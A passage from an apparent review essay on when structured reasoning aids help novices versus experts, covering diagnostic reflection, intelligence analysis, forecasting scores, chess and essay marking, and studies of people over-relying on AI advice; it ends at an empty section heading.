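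The worked examples in research on the expertise reversal effect supply content, so the finding that guidance helps novices and stops helping as they learn does not necessarily contradict the strong claim. In diagnosis, the equivalent of a worked example is a reflection table that an expert has completed. A blank table is much more like an unsolved problem, because the student has to search their memory for diseases and findings while keeping the case in mind. If the working-memory explanation is right, this is the kind of task that overloads a beginner. Both lines of research would then lead us to expect that novices gain more from content aids and knowledgeable people more from process aids.

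### Naming the diseases or completing the table

Two experiments tested part of this prediction. In *Effects of free, cued and modelled reflection on medical students' diagnostic competence* (Ibiapina, Mamede and colleagues, 2014), 58 fifth-year and 57 sixth-year students practised on eight cases with a blank table, a table that named the alternative diagnoses, or a completed table. They then diagnosed new patients, immediately and again a week later. Students who had practised with either the named diagnoses or the completed table did better than those who had used the blank one. Studying a completed table took less effort than filling one in, but students learned no more from it than from a table that only named the diagnoses.

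The last result was unexpected, since the completed table contained far more information. Members of the team suspected the expertise reversal effect. Students near the end of medical school might know enough to make good use of the names alone. If so, beginners should still benefit more from the completed table. They tested this in the experiment with 80 third-year students, who had no clinical experience. The students practised on nine cases and took a test on new patients two weeks later.

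| Table used in practice | Score on diseases practised | Score on related diseases not practised | Effort of reflecting (1 to 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank (free) | 0.41 | 0.18 | 6.5 |
| Diagnoses named (cued) | 0.58 | 0.14 | 6.3 |
| Completed by an expert (modelled) | 0.54 | 0.19 | 4.1 |

The prediction failed, because the completed table again helped students no more than the names did. Only the cued group did significantly better than the free group, but the modelled group's score was so close to the cued group's that this difference in significance means little. Mamede and colleagues conjecture that simple schemas form early in medical training because medical knowledge is organised around diseases, so even third-year students had something to build on.

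Some of the 17-point advantage from naming the diagnoses may also come from more practice on the tested diseases rather than better reflection on each one. The cued tables directed students to the diseases that would be tested two weeks later, while students with a blank table chose their own alternatives and may have spent time on diseases that weren't tested. This may not matter to a teacher, because directing practice is part of the job.

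The results for related diseases show more clearly that reflecting with a blank table can't strengthen an illness script that never comes to mind. These diseases, such as cancer of the pancreas, were plausible alternatives for the practice cases but were never the correct diagnosis. The researchers thought the free group might do better on them, since only those students could consider them during practice. But the students rarely did, and two of the four diseases never came up. All three groups then scored below 0.20 on the related diseases.

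### Both kinds of aid at both levels of knowledge

To find out whether content aids suit novices and process aids suit experts, researchers would have to give both kinds of aid to both groups. None of the experiments described so far does this fully. Ibiapina and colleagues come closest. They compared a blank table with tables that supplied content, using fifth-year and sixth-year medical students, and found no significant interaction with year of training. But the two years are too alike for this to be strong evidence. Kämmer and colleagues tested both kinds of aid on students from a single year, and the 2010 Rotterdam experiment gave students and residents the same process aid but no content aid.

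The Berlin and Rotterdam studies are hard to combine because they used different cases and procedures. Content helped the Berlin students, while the blank form seemed to help only the Rotterdam residents, but the gap between residents and students in Rotterdam could easily be due to chance. Experts may benefit from content too. Sibbald, de Bruin and van Merriënboer reported in 2013 that checklists improved experts' diagnostic decisions.

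A better experiment would first test what students and experienced doctors know about each disease. It would then give them the same cases with a blank form, a list of diagnoses or no aid. Choosing the cases would be difficult, because cases hard enough to leave the doctors room for improvement may be too hard for the students. One solution would be to use cases of common diseases with a misleading feature, which people can misdiagnose even when they know the disease well.

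### Practice that pays off a week later

The comparisons with a blank table in the last two experiments don't show whether reflecting with a blank table is better than not reflecting at all. Two earlier experiments addressed this. In the first, *Reflection as a strategy to foster medical students' acquisition of diagnostic competence* (Mamede, van Gog and colleagues, 2012), 46 fourth-year students practised on six cases by structured reflection, by giving an immediate diagnosis, or by listing several possible diagnoses (a "differential diagnosis"). They then diagnosed new patients with the same diseases, straight afterwards and again a week later.

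In *How can students' diagnostic competence benefit most from practice with clinical cases?*, Mamede, van Gog and colleagues (2014) compared the same kinds of practice in 110 fourth-year students. They tested the students only after a week, but included diseases that were not in the practice cases.

| Method of practice | 2012: straight afterwards | 2012: a week later | 2014: a week later | 2014: related new diseases, a week later |
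|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured reflection | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Several diagnoses | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| One diagnosis | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.32 |

Reflection did not make the students more accurate on the practice cases in either experiment. In the 2012 experiment, those who had reflected did worse on the test that followed. A week later, the students who had reflected did better than both other groups in both experiments, by between 14 and 31 points. The first day's results alone would have suggested that reflection is useless for students, or even harmful.

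A procedure can fail to improve the current diagnosis and still improve later ones, because diagnosing a patient and learning from the patient are different tasks. Suppose a student is unsure whether a patient has hepatitis or a gallstone blocking the bile duct. He fills in the table by comparing the fever, pain and blood results with what he remembers of each disease. His diagnosis may not improve, because he ranks the two diseases using the same patchy knowledge as before. But he has now connected these findings with both diseases and noticed where the two differ, so the right disease is more likely to come to mind at once when he sees a similar patient the following week.

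The students' worse performance immediately after reflecting is harder to explain. Mamede and colleagues suggest exhaustion or short-term confusion, and found some support for this when they later compared free, cued and modelled reflection. All three groups did about equally well on their first three practice cases. By the last three, the free-reflection group, who worked with a blank table, gave less accurate first diagnoses than the others and found them more of an effort. But by then the other students had repeatedly seen the names of the relevant diseases, so the gap may have opened because they improved, not because the free-reflection group became tired or confused.

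Tiredness also can't easily explain the size of the recovery. The 2012 students who reflected went from 0.48 to 0.66 in a week, while the other two groups got worse. Perhaps reflection made students aware of what they didn't know, and they looked it up. The blank table would then have helped by sending them to a source of content. But only 12 of the 80 third-year students said they had studied the diseases between practice and test. The 2012 experiment was also small, so chance could explain part of these changes. The advantage after a week is more trustworthy, because it appeared again in the larger 2014 experiment.

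These results don't refute the strong claim, which is about accuracy on the case at hand. The fourth-year students also had some relevant knowledge, since they could diagnose a good share of the cases without reflecting. But the results count against the practical conclusion that students should put off structured reflection until they know more, because recognising the disease in a real patient later matters much more for a student than diagnosing a practice case more accurately.

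### Reflection with virtual patients

Other researchers have not always found this benefit. *Learning to diagnose accurately through virtual patients* (Fink, Heitzmann and colleagues, 2021) tested 121 third- to fifth-year medical students in Munich. The students questioned patients, played by actors on video, by choosing from a menu of 69 questions. They diagnosed three patients in a first test, three for practice and three in a final test. During practice, one group stopped halfway through each patient to reflect, another reflected just before the final diagnosis, and a control group did neither. The reflection phases lasted a little over four minutes and used questions based on the scripts of Mamede and colleagues.

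On the final test, the control group scored 0.34, the group that reflected halfway scored 0.37, and the group that reflected at the end scored 0.44, but these differences were not significant. Students who knew more at the start were not significantly more likely to improve either. Among those who reflected, improvement from the first test to the last correlated at 0.12 with knowledge of the subject and at 0.10 with knowledge of diagnostic strategies.

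Fink and colleagues think the format may explain why reflection didn't help. In most earlier experiments, students read a complete written case, but in this one they gathered the information step by step. Each new answer from the patient gave them a reason to reconsider, so they may have been reflecting without being told to. This could well be true, and it would mean reflection is less useful when students already have opportunities to pause.

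The timing of the test is at least as likely an explanation. The students took it immediately after practice, and in the 2012 study, students who had reflected did worse than the others at that point. Fink and colleagues acknowledge that a later test might have shown a benefit. They also showed every student, including the controls, a video of an expert's solution after each practice patient. If students mainly need content, the videos could have hidden most of the effect of reflection.

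The experiment was also not precise enough to rule out a sizeable benefit. The researchers dropped one patient from the first test and one from the last because almost nobody diagnosed them correctly, so each score rests on two patients. Taken together, the students who reflected scored about seven points higher than the controls, with a margin of error of about 12. This result is compatible with a true gain of 15 points, similar to the one in 2012.

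During practice, reflection seemed to help slightly with the patient at hand. Students improved their working diagnosis in 7% of reflection phases, made it worse in 3% and left it unchanged in 90%. They kept a completely wrong diagnosis in a quarter of all reflection phases. The small gain during practice and lack of a clear gain afterwards are the reverse of the 2012 pattern.

The finding about prior knowledge needs the most caution. Fink and colleagues cite two meta-analyses by Olga Chernikova and colleagues in which reflection helped learners with high prior knowledge more than those with low prior knowledge, as the weak claim predicts. Those analyses classed learners by their years of training and familiarity with the content, so Fink and colleagues suggest that large differences in expertise matter more than small differences in knowledge among students. But improvement measured on so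 few patients is bound to be erratic, which makes any correlation with it look weaker than it is. Even ignoring this measurement error, the true correlation between improvement and knowledge of the subject could be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.3. A stronger correlation would also have been inconclusive without the control group's correlation for comparison, because students who know more may learn more from any kind of practice.

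## Evidence from intelligence analysis, forecasting, chess and marking

A doctor filling in a reflection form has to remember what hyperthyroidism looks like, because the form doesn't describe it. Other kinds of judgement rely less on memory. An intelligence analyst may have the facts in a file but combine them wrongly, since that step requires general rules of inference. A chess player can see the whole board but has to search through possible moves, and may overlook a reply. If structured reasoning fails novices in medicine because they lack medical facts, it could still help novices who have the facts in front of them.

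### The matrix of competing hypotheses

Richards Heuer of the Central Intelligence Agency devised the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to settle on one explanation and then collect support for it. In *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, he calls ACH a "surprisingly effective, proven process". American and British government handbooks recommend it.

The analyst writes the hypotheses across the top of a matrix and the evidence down the side. She works along each row, rating how well that piece of evidence fits each hypothesis, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent). She removes evidence that doesn't help distinguish between the hypotheses, then adds up only the negative scores. The hypothesis with the least evidence against it ranks first. Finally, she checks whether the ranking depends on a few critical pieces of evidence and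 lists future events to watch for.

A blank matrix is a process aid, like a blank reflection form. The analyst works along the rows, comparing every hypothesis against one piece of evidence before moving to the next, which should make it easier to spot the features that distinguish the hypotheses.

The scoring is more questionable, because it ranks hypotheses by their negative scores alone. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) gives an example with five pieces of evidence, in which hypothesis A scores 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2, and hypothesis B scores 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1. B ranks first because its negative total is −1 and A's is −2, although four of the five items strongly favour A. Mandel and colleagues suspect that the rule misapplies Karl Popper's idea that evidence can refute a theory but never prove it. One black swan refutes "all swans are white",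 but a single report can rarely refute the claim that a particular country is building a nuclear weapon.

### An explosion on a battleship

The best-known experiment on ACH seems to show the reverse of the medical pattern. In *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, Cheikes, Brown and colleagues (2004) recruited 24 employees of a research corporation, 12 of whom had worked as intelligence analysts for a median of 9.5 years. The team later published it in a journal under the same title, as Lehner, Adelman and colleagues (2008).

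Participants had to explain an explosion in a gun turret of the battleship USS Iowa in April 1989. The three possible explanations were that a crewman rammed the powder bags in too hard, that friction caused a spark, or that the gun captain hid an incendiary device. Participants read 60 pieces of evidence in four rounds and divided 100 points among the explanations after each round. Half of them, chosen at random, learned ACH and filled in the matrix as they read. The others rated the evidence on the same scale after they had finished.

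The researchers measured confirmation bias as the correlation between a person's confidence in an explanation after one round and how strongly that person thought the next round's evidence supported it. A correlation of zero would mean that people's earlier beliefs were unrelated to their ratings.

| | Without ACH | With ACH |
|---|---|---|
| No experience as an analyst | 0.77 (5 people) | 0.19 (7 people) |
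| Experience as an analyst | 0.18 (7 people) | 0.30 (5 people) |

Inexperienced people showed significantly less bias after using the matrix, and the reduction was large, but there was no significant difference among experienced people. This appears to support the rival claim that novices gain more.

Cheikes and colleagues tested each group separately but did not test the interaction. By their method, the interaction would be about 3.4 standard errors from zero, which is strong evidence. But that method counts nine pairs of ratings from one person as if they came from nine people. If each correlation is treated as coming from only five or seven people, the figure falls to about 2.4. That figure still assumes that the nine correlations in each group are independent, though the same few people produced all of them.

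A larger problem is that the former analysts' experience was in weighing evidence, not in naval gunnery, and the two groups had similar prior knowledge of the explosion. The experiment therefore provides almost no evidence on whether structured reasoning requires knowledge of the subject. It suggests that structure may replace some of the general skill that analysts acquire on the job. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, also point out that the experienced group showed less bias to begin with, so ACH had little to remove.

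The experiment also did not measure accuracy, because nobody has conclusively established what caused the explosion. The correlation may partly reflect something other than bias. Someone who doubts that a spark could ignite the powder will have little confidence in the friction theory and will logically give little weight to later evidence for it. In a group of five, one or two people with such firm views could raise the correlation considerably.

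The researchers had also chosen the evidence so that early items favoured the crewman and the gun captain, while the full set favoured friction. After all 60 items, both groups still gave the crewman the most points, averaging 36 with ACH and 43 without. ACH is meant to counter this attachment to an early favourite, but it did not significantly reduce it.

### Four tribes and twelve clues

Mandel and colleagues tested accuracy by inventing a problem with a calculable answer. A captured man belonged to one of four tribes, and intelligence analysts had to judge how likely each tribe was. They knew the size of each tribe, how common 12 characteristics were in it, and which of these characteristics the man had. Mandel and colleagues randomly assigned 50 British analysts, with an average of 14 months' experience, to do the task either before or after half a day of ACH training.

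The analysts had every relevant fact on paper, so none could fail for lack of knowledge about the tribes. They had to combine the facts, which Bayes' theorem does by multiplying ratios. For example, the man speaks Zimban, as do 75% of the Conda and 25% of the Dengo, so this clue favours the Conda by three to one. He has no political affiliation, which is true of 25% of the Conda and 75% of the Dengo, so that clue cancels the first. Multiplied together, the ratios for all 12 clues favour the Conda by 2.25 to one. But the population has only two Conda for every three Dengo (30% against 45%), which reduces the odds to 1.5 to one.

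The next table gives the results for all four tribes. The last column is the answer Mandel and colleagues calculated, assuming the clues are independent within each tribe. The middle column is the result of the same calculation without the tribes' sizes.

| Tribe | Share of population | Probability from the clues alone | Probability from clues and population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acanda | 5% | 36% | 8% |
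| Bango | 20% | 16% | 15% |
| Conda | 30% | 33% | 46% |
| Dengo | 45% | 15% | 31% |

An analyst who weighed all 12 clues perfectly but ignored the tribes' sizes would choose the Acanda, the least likely of the four. ACH has no step that prompts the analyst to consider such base rates. Dhami and colleagues coded the same analysts' written work to see who had used base rates.

| | With ACH | Without ACH |
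|---|---|---|
| Chose the Conda as most likely | 36% | 33% |
| Average error in the four probabilities | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Used the tribes' sizes | 12% | 52% |
| Correlation between rated and actual usefulness of the clues | 0.68 | 0.17 |

The two groups did not differ significantly in their choices or in their average error. Random numbers would have produced an average error of 0.33, so neither group did well. The difference in choices has a margin of error of about 27 percentage points, so the result is compatible with a substantial benefit or harm.

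In the last row, analysts who used ACH were much better at judging which clues were useful, but their probabilities were no more accurate. According to the argument for the strong claim, a judge must recognise discriminating features to correct an error. These analysts recognised them, but that wasn't enough because they still had to combine them. In the group without ACH, people who judged the clues better also tended to make smaller errors. This relationship almost disappeared in the group that used ACH.

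The trial compared ACH training with a lighter set of instructions, rather than structure with no structure. The researchers asked the untrained analysts to consider all the hypotheses, name the most diagnostic evidence and explain why they rejected the alternatives, which is close to deliberate reflection. Fourteen of these 25 untrained analysts also drew a matrix with hypotheses in the columns, unprompted. Only five of the 25 trained analysts followed the rule of counting inconsistent evidence alone, and 19 added up evidence on both sides, so the result shows what ACH training does in practice.

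This trial is consistent with the strong claim, which doesn't imply that structure helps everyone with the relevant knowledge. But the trial shows that a structured procedure can fail even when people are given every relevant fact.

### Later trials of the matrix

Other experiments have also found little benefit. Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin (2020), in *Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis*, compared ACH with a method based on Bayes' theorem and found that neither made probability judgements more accurate. People using ACH also tended to count two perfectly correlated clues as independent evidence. Rating each row separately makes this mistake easy, just as a reader might count two newspaper reports as two sources when one copied the other.

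In a larger experiment, reported in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, Karvetski and Mandel (2020) asked 227 Canadian graduates from an online panel to judge whether suspects in six graffiti cases were gang members or street artists. The evidence was deliberately vague, with phrases such as "highly likely" and codes for how reliable an informant was. This is closer to real intelligence work than exact percentages are, but it meant the researchers could measure only coherence, not accuracy. Coherence requires, for example, that the probabilities a person gives to two explanations add up to 100% when exactly one of them must be true. ACH gave no advantage on any of several tests of coherence.

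Whitesmith studied confirmation bias again in *The Efficacy of ACH in Mitigating Serial Position Effects and Confirmation Bias* (2020). Her participants analysed a disguised version of the intelligence on Iraqi biological and nuclear weapons that the United States used to support its 2003 invasion. The version of ACH then taught to British analysts had no significant effect on confirmation bias, or on the tendency to give evidence more weight because of its position in the sequence.

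None of these trials exactly repeated the battleship experiment, so they don't rule out a benefit for people with no experience of analysis. But that experiment had only 24 people in four groups, which Karvetski and Mandel consider too few for reliable findings. That seems right, so the experiment is weak support for the rival claim. The later trials don't compare novices with experts.

Defenders of structured techniques also value them for reasons other than accuracy. Gustafson argues in *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military* that they leave a record that colleagues can review and revise as events develop. This is an advantage if the record matches the reasoning. In the tribe experiment, however, nine of the 25 analysts trained in ACH reached final conclusions that did not match their own revised matrices. All 16 untrained analysts whose work Dhami and colleagues could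 check reached conclusions that matched their notes.

### Scoring a forecast

Gustafson also stresses that forecasters need feedback, and mentions the Brier score as a measure of their accuracy. For a question with a yes-or-no answer, the score is (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. (Some researchers add the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles every score.)

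If an event's true probability is *q*, the expected score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The second term on the right doesn't depend on the forecast, so the forecaster does best by making *p* equal to *q*. The first term is the penalty for being too confident or not confident enough. Suppose events that an analyst calls 70% likely actually happen 85% of the time. Her expected score is 0.15. If she had said 85%, it would have been 0.1275, which is 15% better.

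Mandel and colleagues cite research by Mandel and Barnes, who found that intelligence analysts' strategic forecasts were underconfident and that making them more extreme afterward could remove much of the bias. Someone with no knowledge of the subject could make this correction using a record of the analysts' past forecasts. The original forecasts must still reflect some knowledge, because the correction can't predict which events will happen.

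Another correction makes probabilities add up to 100%. The 50 analysts in the tribe experiment gave four exclusive possibilities a total probability of 177% with ACH and 154% without it. Mandel and colleagues replaced each analyst's answers with the closest set that totalled 100%. For instance, if an analyst had given the tribes 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%, the correction would subtract five points from each. This reduced the average error from 0.23 to 0.15. Averaging the corrected answers of all 50 analysts reduced it to 0.09.

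The same correction also reduced the error of random numbers, from 0.33 to 0.21. Random numbers contain no knowledge of the tribes, so on this measure a rule can improve accuracy without any subject knowledge, and the strong claim is false. But the correction can't reorder the tribes from most to least likely, so it doesn't help anyone choose the right one. Ranking the tribes is the measure most like a diagnosis, and averaging over more analysts improved the ranking while averaging over more random numbers did not, so on that measure the procedure helped only when the judges knew something.

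Analysts can also learn rules of inference before they judge. Mandel (2015), in *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts*, gave 43 analysts a set of probability problems before and immediately after brief instruction in how to represent and combine the information. The instruction used natural sampling trees, which replace percentages with counts of people. In the tribe problem, such a tree might start with 1,000 inhabitants, of whom 50 are Acanda and 300 are Conda. Five of the Acanda (10%) and 270 of the Conda (90%) are under 40. The analyst can then see that a person under 40 is 54 times as likely to be Conda as Acanda, and the counts make the tribes' sizes hard to overlook.

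After the instruction, the analysts' probabilities added up better and agreed more closely with Bayes' theorem. According to Karvetski and Mandel, the share of analysts whose choices matched their own probabilities on all eight problems rose from 53% to 83%. Practice may account for part of the gain, because the same people were tested before and after. The second test came straight after the instruction, so it can't show whether the gain lasts.

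Sampling trees are more promising than ACH for people without expertise, probably because they teach a correct method for combining facts, even though they add no facts about tribes, diseases or foreign governments. Mandel's result is compatible with the strong claim if "relevant knowledge" includes facts printed in the problem. But the claim would then have much less to do with expertise, because a complete newcomer could benefit once given the facts.

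### Chess moves and essay marks

Whether a novice can use a procedure therefore depends on what it leaves the user to supply. The last column of this table contains predictions based on the demands of each task, not experimental results.

| Procedure | What the user has to supply | Who should gain |
|---|---|---|
| Reflection form for a diagnosis | Facts about diseases | People who know the disease but misread the case |
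| ACH matrix with all the facts given | A sound way to combine the evidence | People who already have one |
| Sampling tree with all the facts given | Simple arithmetic | Most people, whatever their background |
| Checking the opponent's replies in chess | Search, and judgement of the resulting positions | Beginners on simple threats, strong players on deep ones |
| Scoring rubric for an essay | Recognition that an essay meets a criterion | Novices, where the criteria are easy to see |

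A chess beginner who knows only how the pieces move can check, before each move, every capture his opponent could make in reply, and he may notice that his intended move loses his queen. He doesn't need to remember earlier games, because the pieces are in view and the rules determine which replies are legal. He can then check other moves the same way until he finds a safe one. A medical student who rejects a diagnosis, however, doesn't have the alternatives in front of him.

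Knowledge matters more as the search gets deeper. If each position has about 30 legal moves, there are about 900 possible sequences of two moves and 810,000 of four, which is too many for anyone to examine in a few minutes. A strong player knows which few are worth examining and can judge the resulting positions, so she should make better use of the same time. In chess, then, the weak claim is plausible for difficult positions, but the strong claim is hard to believe because even a beginner can catch some of his own blunders.

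Marking an essay falls between chess and medicine. The marker can see the whole essay and has a rubric that supplies the criteria, but needs knowledge to apply some of them. A marker who doesn't know the period can check whether a history essay names three causes of a war, but not whether they were really causes.

This is why agreement between markers is a poor substitute for accuracy. Two novices using this rubric might mark ten essays and both give every essay the point for naming three causes, so they agree every time. If four of the essays name causes that had nothing to do with the war, both novices are wrong about those four, and comparing their marks would not reveal the error. A historian would correctly withhold the point from those four essays.

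The battleship experiment is an example of greater disagreement without worse judgement. The former analysts' ratings varied more than the inexperienced participants' on 84 of the 120 pieces of evidence that the researchers compared, and less on only 31. Yet the analysts showed less confirmation bias, with an overall correlation of 0.23 against 0.47. Lehner and colleagues also report that participants tended to agree on which explanation a piece of evidence supported but not on how important the evidence was. A rubric with fixed points would remove disagreements about importance, but whether the marks became more accurate would depend on how well its author had chosen the points.

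The same condition applies to using a rule consistently. In the tribe experiment, four of the five analysts who scored the evidence consistently chose the right tribe, compared with nine of the 29 who scored it inconsistently. That is encouraging, but five people are too few to show much. If all 50 analysts had weighed the clues perfectly but ignored the tribes' sizes, they would all have chosen the Acanda, which had an 8% chance of being right.

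## People who judge with an AI system's reasoning in front of them

A rubric gives a marker the same facts for every essay, but an AI system can explain a particular case. Suppose a medical student shows a chatbot the notes on the patient with weak muscles who takes pravastatin. The chatbot might diagnose statin myopathy and explain that statins can damage muscle, that anxiety can quicken the pulse, and that some patients with statin myopathy have normal creatine kinase. These general facts are all true, and the student may not have known the last one. But the diagnosis is wrong, because the patient has an overactive thyroid.

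With a blank reflection form, most of the student's mistakes would come from what he left out. With the explanation, he can also adopt mistakes he would never have made himself. To find the flaw, he has to know that an overactive thyroid explains all the findings, the same knowledge he needed for the form. His task is easier in one way, because he only has to recognise whether a claim is sound rather than come up with it. Explanations might therefore help people who know enough to recognise the right answer but not enough to recall it.

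The argument for the strong claim covers only aids that add no facts. An AI system's reasoning can add facts, so the argument doesn't rule out a gain for novices who see it. Novices could even gain without understanding the explanation, by accepting the answer of a system that is usually right.

### Deferring and checking

A person defers when she accepts the system's answer because the system gave it, and checks when she accepts or rejects the answer based on whether the reasoning holds up. Overall accuracy can't show which she is doing. In the invented example below, the system is right in 80 of 100 cases.

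| Invented reader | Right when the advice is right (80 cases) | Right when the advice is wrong (20 cases) | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works alone | 65% | 40% | 60% |
| Always defers | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| Checks the advice | 85% | 60% | 80% |

Deferring to an AI system and checking its reasoning both add 20 points to accuracy. They differ only when the advice is wrong. People who defer then accept the wrong answer, which is called over-reliance, and their accuracy falls. Checking raises accuracy in those cases, or at least keeps it from falling. Most people do some of each, so a fall shows only that deferring had the larger effect.

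Deferring also affects who gains. Let *p* be the share of cases a person gets right alone and *a* the share the system gets right. If she accepts the system's answer in a randomly chosen share *d* of cases, her accuracy is

(1 − *d*)*p* + *da* = *p* + *d*(*a* − *p*)

If a reader defers to the system in a share *d* of cases, her accuracy rises by *d*(*a* − *p*), where *a* is the system's accuracy and *p* is her own, so she gains more the less she knows. When the system is right 80% of the time and readers defer in half of all cases, a novice at 50% gains 15 percentage points, an expert at 75% gains 2.5, and an expert at 90% loses 5. The rival claim predicts this same pattern, which appears even if nobody reads the explanation. A larger gain among novices is therefore poor evidence that they can use the reasoning.

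The formula also implies that deferring at random always produces accuracy between the person's own and the system's. People who outperform both must be choosing, with some success, when to trust the system.

### Judging praise for a maths pupil

*AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 47 trained tutors, treated as experts, with 48 people from an online panel, treated as novices. Participants read what a tutor had said to a pupil who had just solved a maths problem and decided whether it was effective praise. Effective praise is specific and credits effort instead of ability, so a bare "good job" doesn't count. Everyone first took a short lesson on these criteria.

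Each participant judged 20 responses without AI and 20 in each of four conditions with it: GPT-4's verdict alone, the verdict with written reasoning, the verdict with the relevant phrases highlighted, and all three together. The researchers chose the responses so that the verdict was right in 16 of every 20. The table converts their published error rates into accuracy for three of the conditions.

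| Group and aid | Right when the verdict is right | Right when the verdict is wrong | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutors, no AI | 75% | 48% | 70% |
| Tutors, verdict only | 79% | 34% | 70% |
| Tutors, verdict and reasoning | 84% | 25% | 73% |
| Novices, no AI | 78% | 46% | 71% |
| Novices, verdict only | 87% | 25% | 74% |
| Novices, verdict and reasoning | 89% | 20% | 75% |

Both groups mostly deferred to the AI. Their accuracy rose when its verdict was right and fell sharply when it was wrong, and written reasoning strengthened both effects. Across the two groups, written reasoning significantly reduced the wrongful rejection of good advice and significantly increased over-reliance, but had no significant effect on overall accuracy. Highlighting had no significant effect on any of these measures.

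People moved at least as far towards wrong advice as towards right advice, which suggests that the reasoning did not help them spot bad verdicts. When the verdict was right, tutors who saw it with the reasoning corrected 38% of the answers they would otherwise have got wrong. When it was wrong, they got wrong 48% of the answers they would otherwise have got right. The figures for novices were 48% and 56%. Participants spent only 10 to 12 seconds on each response when they had reasoning to read, which leaves little time for checking. The first five verdicts in each condition were always right, which may have encouraged participants to trust the rest.

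Novices gained about four points and tutors about two, averaged over the four conditions with AI. Novices followed the AI's wrong verdicts about 80% of the time, and tutors about 70%. Chen and colleagues conclude that novices benefit from trusting the system but also over-rely on it more, while experienced tutors gain less because they override good advice.

The study is weak evidence about expertise, however. The tutors were no better than the novices without AI, so greater skill at this task doesn't explain why they were more sceptical. The direct test of whether AI helped one group more than the other was not significant (p = 0.34). The groups also did not differ significantly in over-reliance when they saw the verdict with written reasoning and no highlighting. Someone who accepted every verdict would have scored 80%, more than either group scored in any condition.

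### Radiologists and the format of an explanation

Most trials with doctors have compared having an AI system with not having one, and *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises several of them. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning over conventional resources. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors diagnosed better with an AI system than with conventional resources, whether the system gave its opinion before or after theirs, but they did not clearly outperform the system alone. Jabbour and colleagues found that systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and that visual explanations did not remove the harm.

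Isolating the effect of written reasoning requires varying it while keeping the rest of the advice the same. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) came close to this in a study of 101 American radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases, using a short description and one or two scans for each case. A control group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis alone, a ranked list of five diagnoses with brief justifications, or a chain of thought, the reasoning a language model writes before its answer.

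| What the radiologists saw | GPT-4 right | Gain over no AI, in points (95% interval) | Wrong diagnoses that radiologists followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis alone | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses | 65% (top of the list) | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63–80% |
| Chain of thought | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

The ranges in the last column depend on whether the text that came with the wrong diagnosis was itself correct.

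Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors. Their figures support this only in comparison with the ranked list. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with a chain of thought as with no reasoning. GPT-4 was right in one more case out of 20 when it wrote out its reasoning, so part of the chain-of-thought group's advantage came from better advice. The group still had an advantage in a regression that adjusted for the model's correctness, but it was no longer significant when the researchers kept only the cases in which GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format. They point out that this also removed cases where the advice made the most difference.

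The ranked list did surprisingly badly. In three of the seven cases where GPT-4's top diagnosis was wrong, the right one was further down the list, but radiologists mostly chose the top one. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five options looks complete, so readers stop thinking of others. The ranking may also matter, because it gives readers an answer to defer to. The list of 17 causes of breathlessness that helped the Berlin students did not indicate which was most likely.

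Experience made little difference to how much radiologists gained from the chain of thought. Specialists diagnosing cases in their own subspecialty were 13 points more accurate with it than without AI, a gain similar to that of the whole sample. If the gain came mainly from better advice, specialists would need it less, unless the cases were hard for them too. But every participant was a radiologist, so the experiment can't show how much a medical student would gain from the same text.

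### When a citation seems to support the answer

An explanation can also give the reader evidence to inspect. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built CORA, a system that searches guidelines and a textbook and cites passages with its answer. They asked 46 physicians working in dermatology 16 multiple-choice questions each. All but three had finished their specialist training, 20 of them at least ten years earlier. For each question, the physicians gave their own answer, saw CORA's, judged whether each cited passage supported CORA's answer, and then kept or changed their own.

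Accuracy rose from 71% to 83%. Of 736 answers, the physicians changed 110 from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong. The chance of correcting a wrong answer (*c*) was therefore 0.51, and the chance of spoiling a right one (*b*) was 0.04. A second look is far more productive when it comes with new content. In Monteiro's experiment, in which residents took a second look with no new information, *c* was 0.04.

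In the published counts, the physicians' accuracy rose from 73% to 90% when CORA was right and fell from 52% to 34% when it was wrong. In all 110 cases where a physician corrected a wrong answer, CORA had given the right one. In another 44 cases, CORA and the physician were both wrong at first, and none of those physicians reached the right answer, even with passages from the medical literature on the screen.

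Physicians followed CORA selectively. Those who had started with a wrong answer adopted CORA's right one in 110 of 171 cases (64%), while those who had started with a right answer switched to CORA's wrong one in 17 of 48 (35%). Whether they switched was closely tied to how they judged the citations. When CORA was wrong and they thought no passage supported its answer, they kept their right answer in 23 of 25 cases, compared with 8 of 23 when they thought a passage did support it.

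Chanda and colleagues argue that a passage can be about the right disease and the right drug without establishing the answer, and that physicians did not reliably notice the difference. They may be right, but the physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, and anyone already inclined to accept it may have read the passage more generously. The numbers are also small, and nobody saw CORA's answers without citations. Still, the study shows that specialist training did not stop physicians from abandoning right answers, even after a step that made them examine the evidence.

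### Logic questions and visual puzzles

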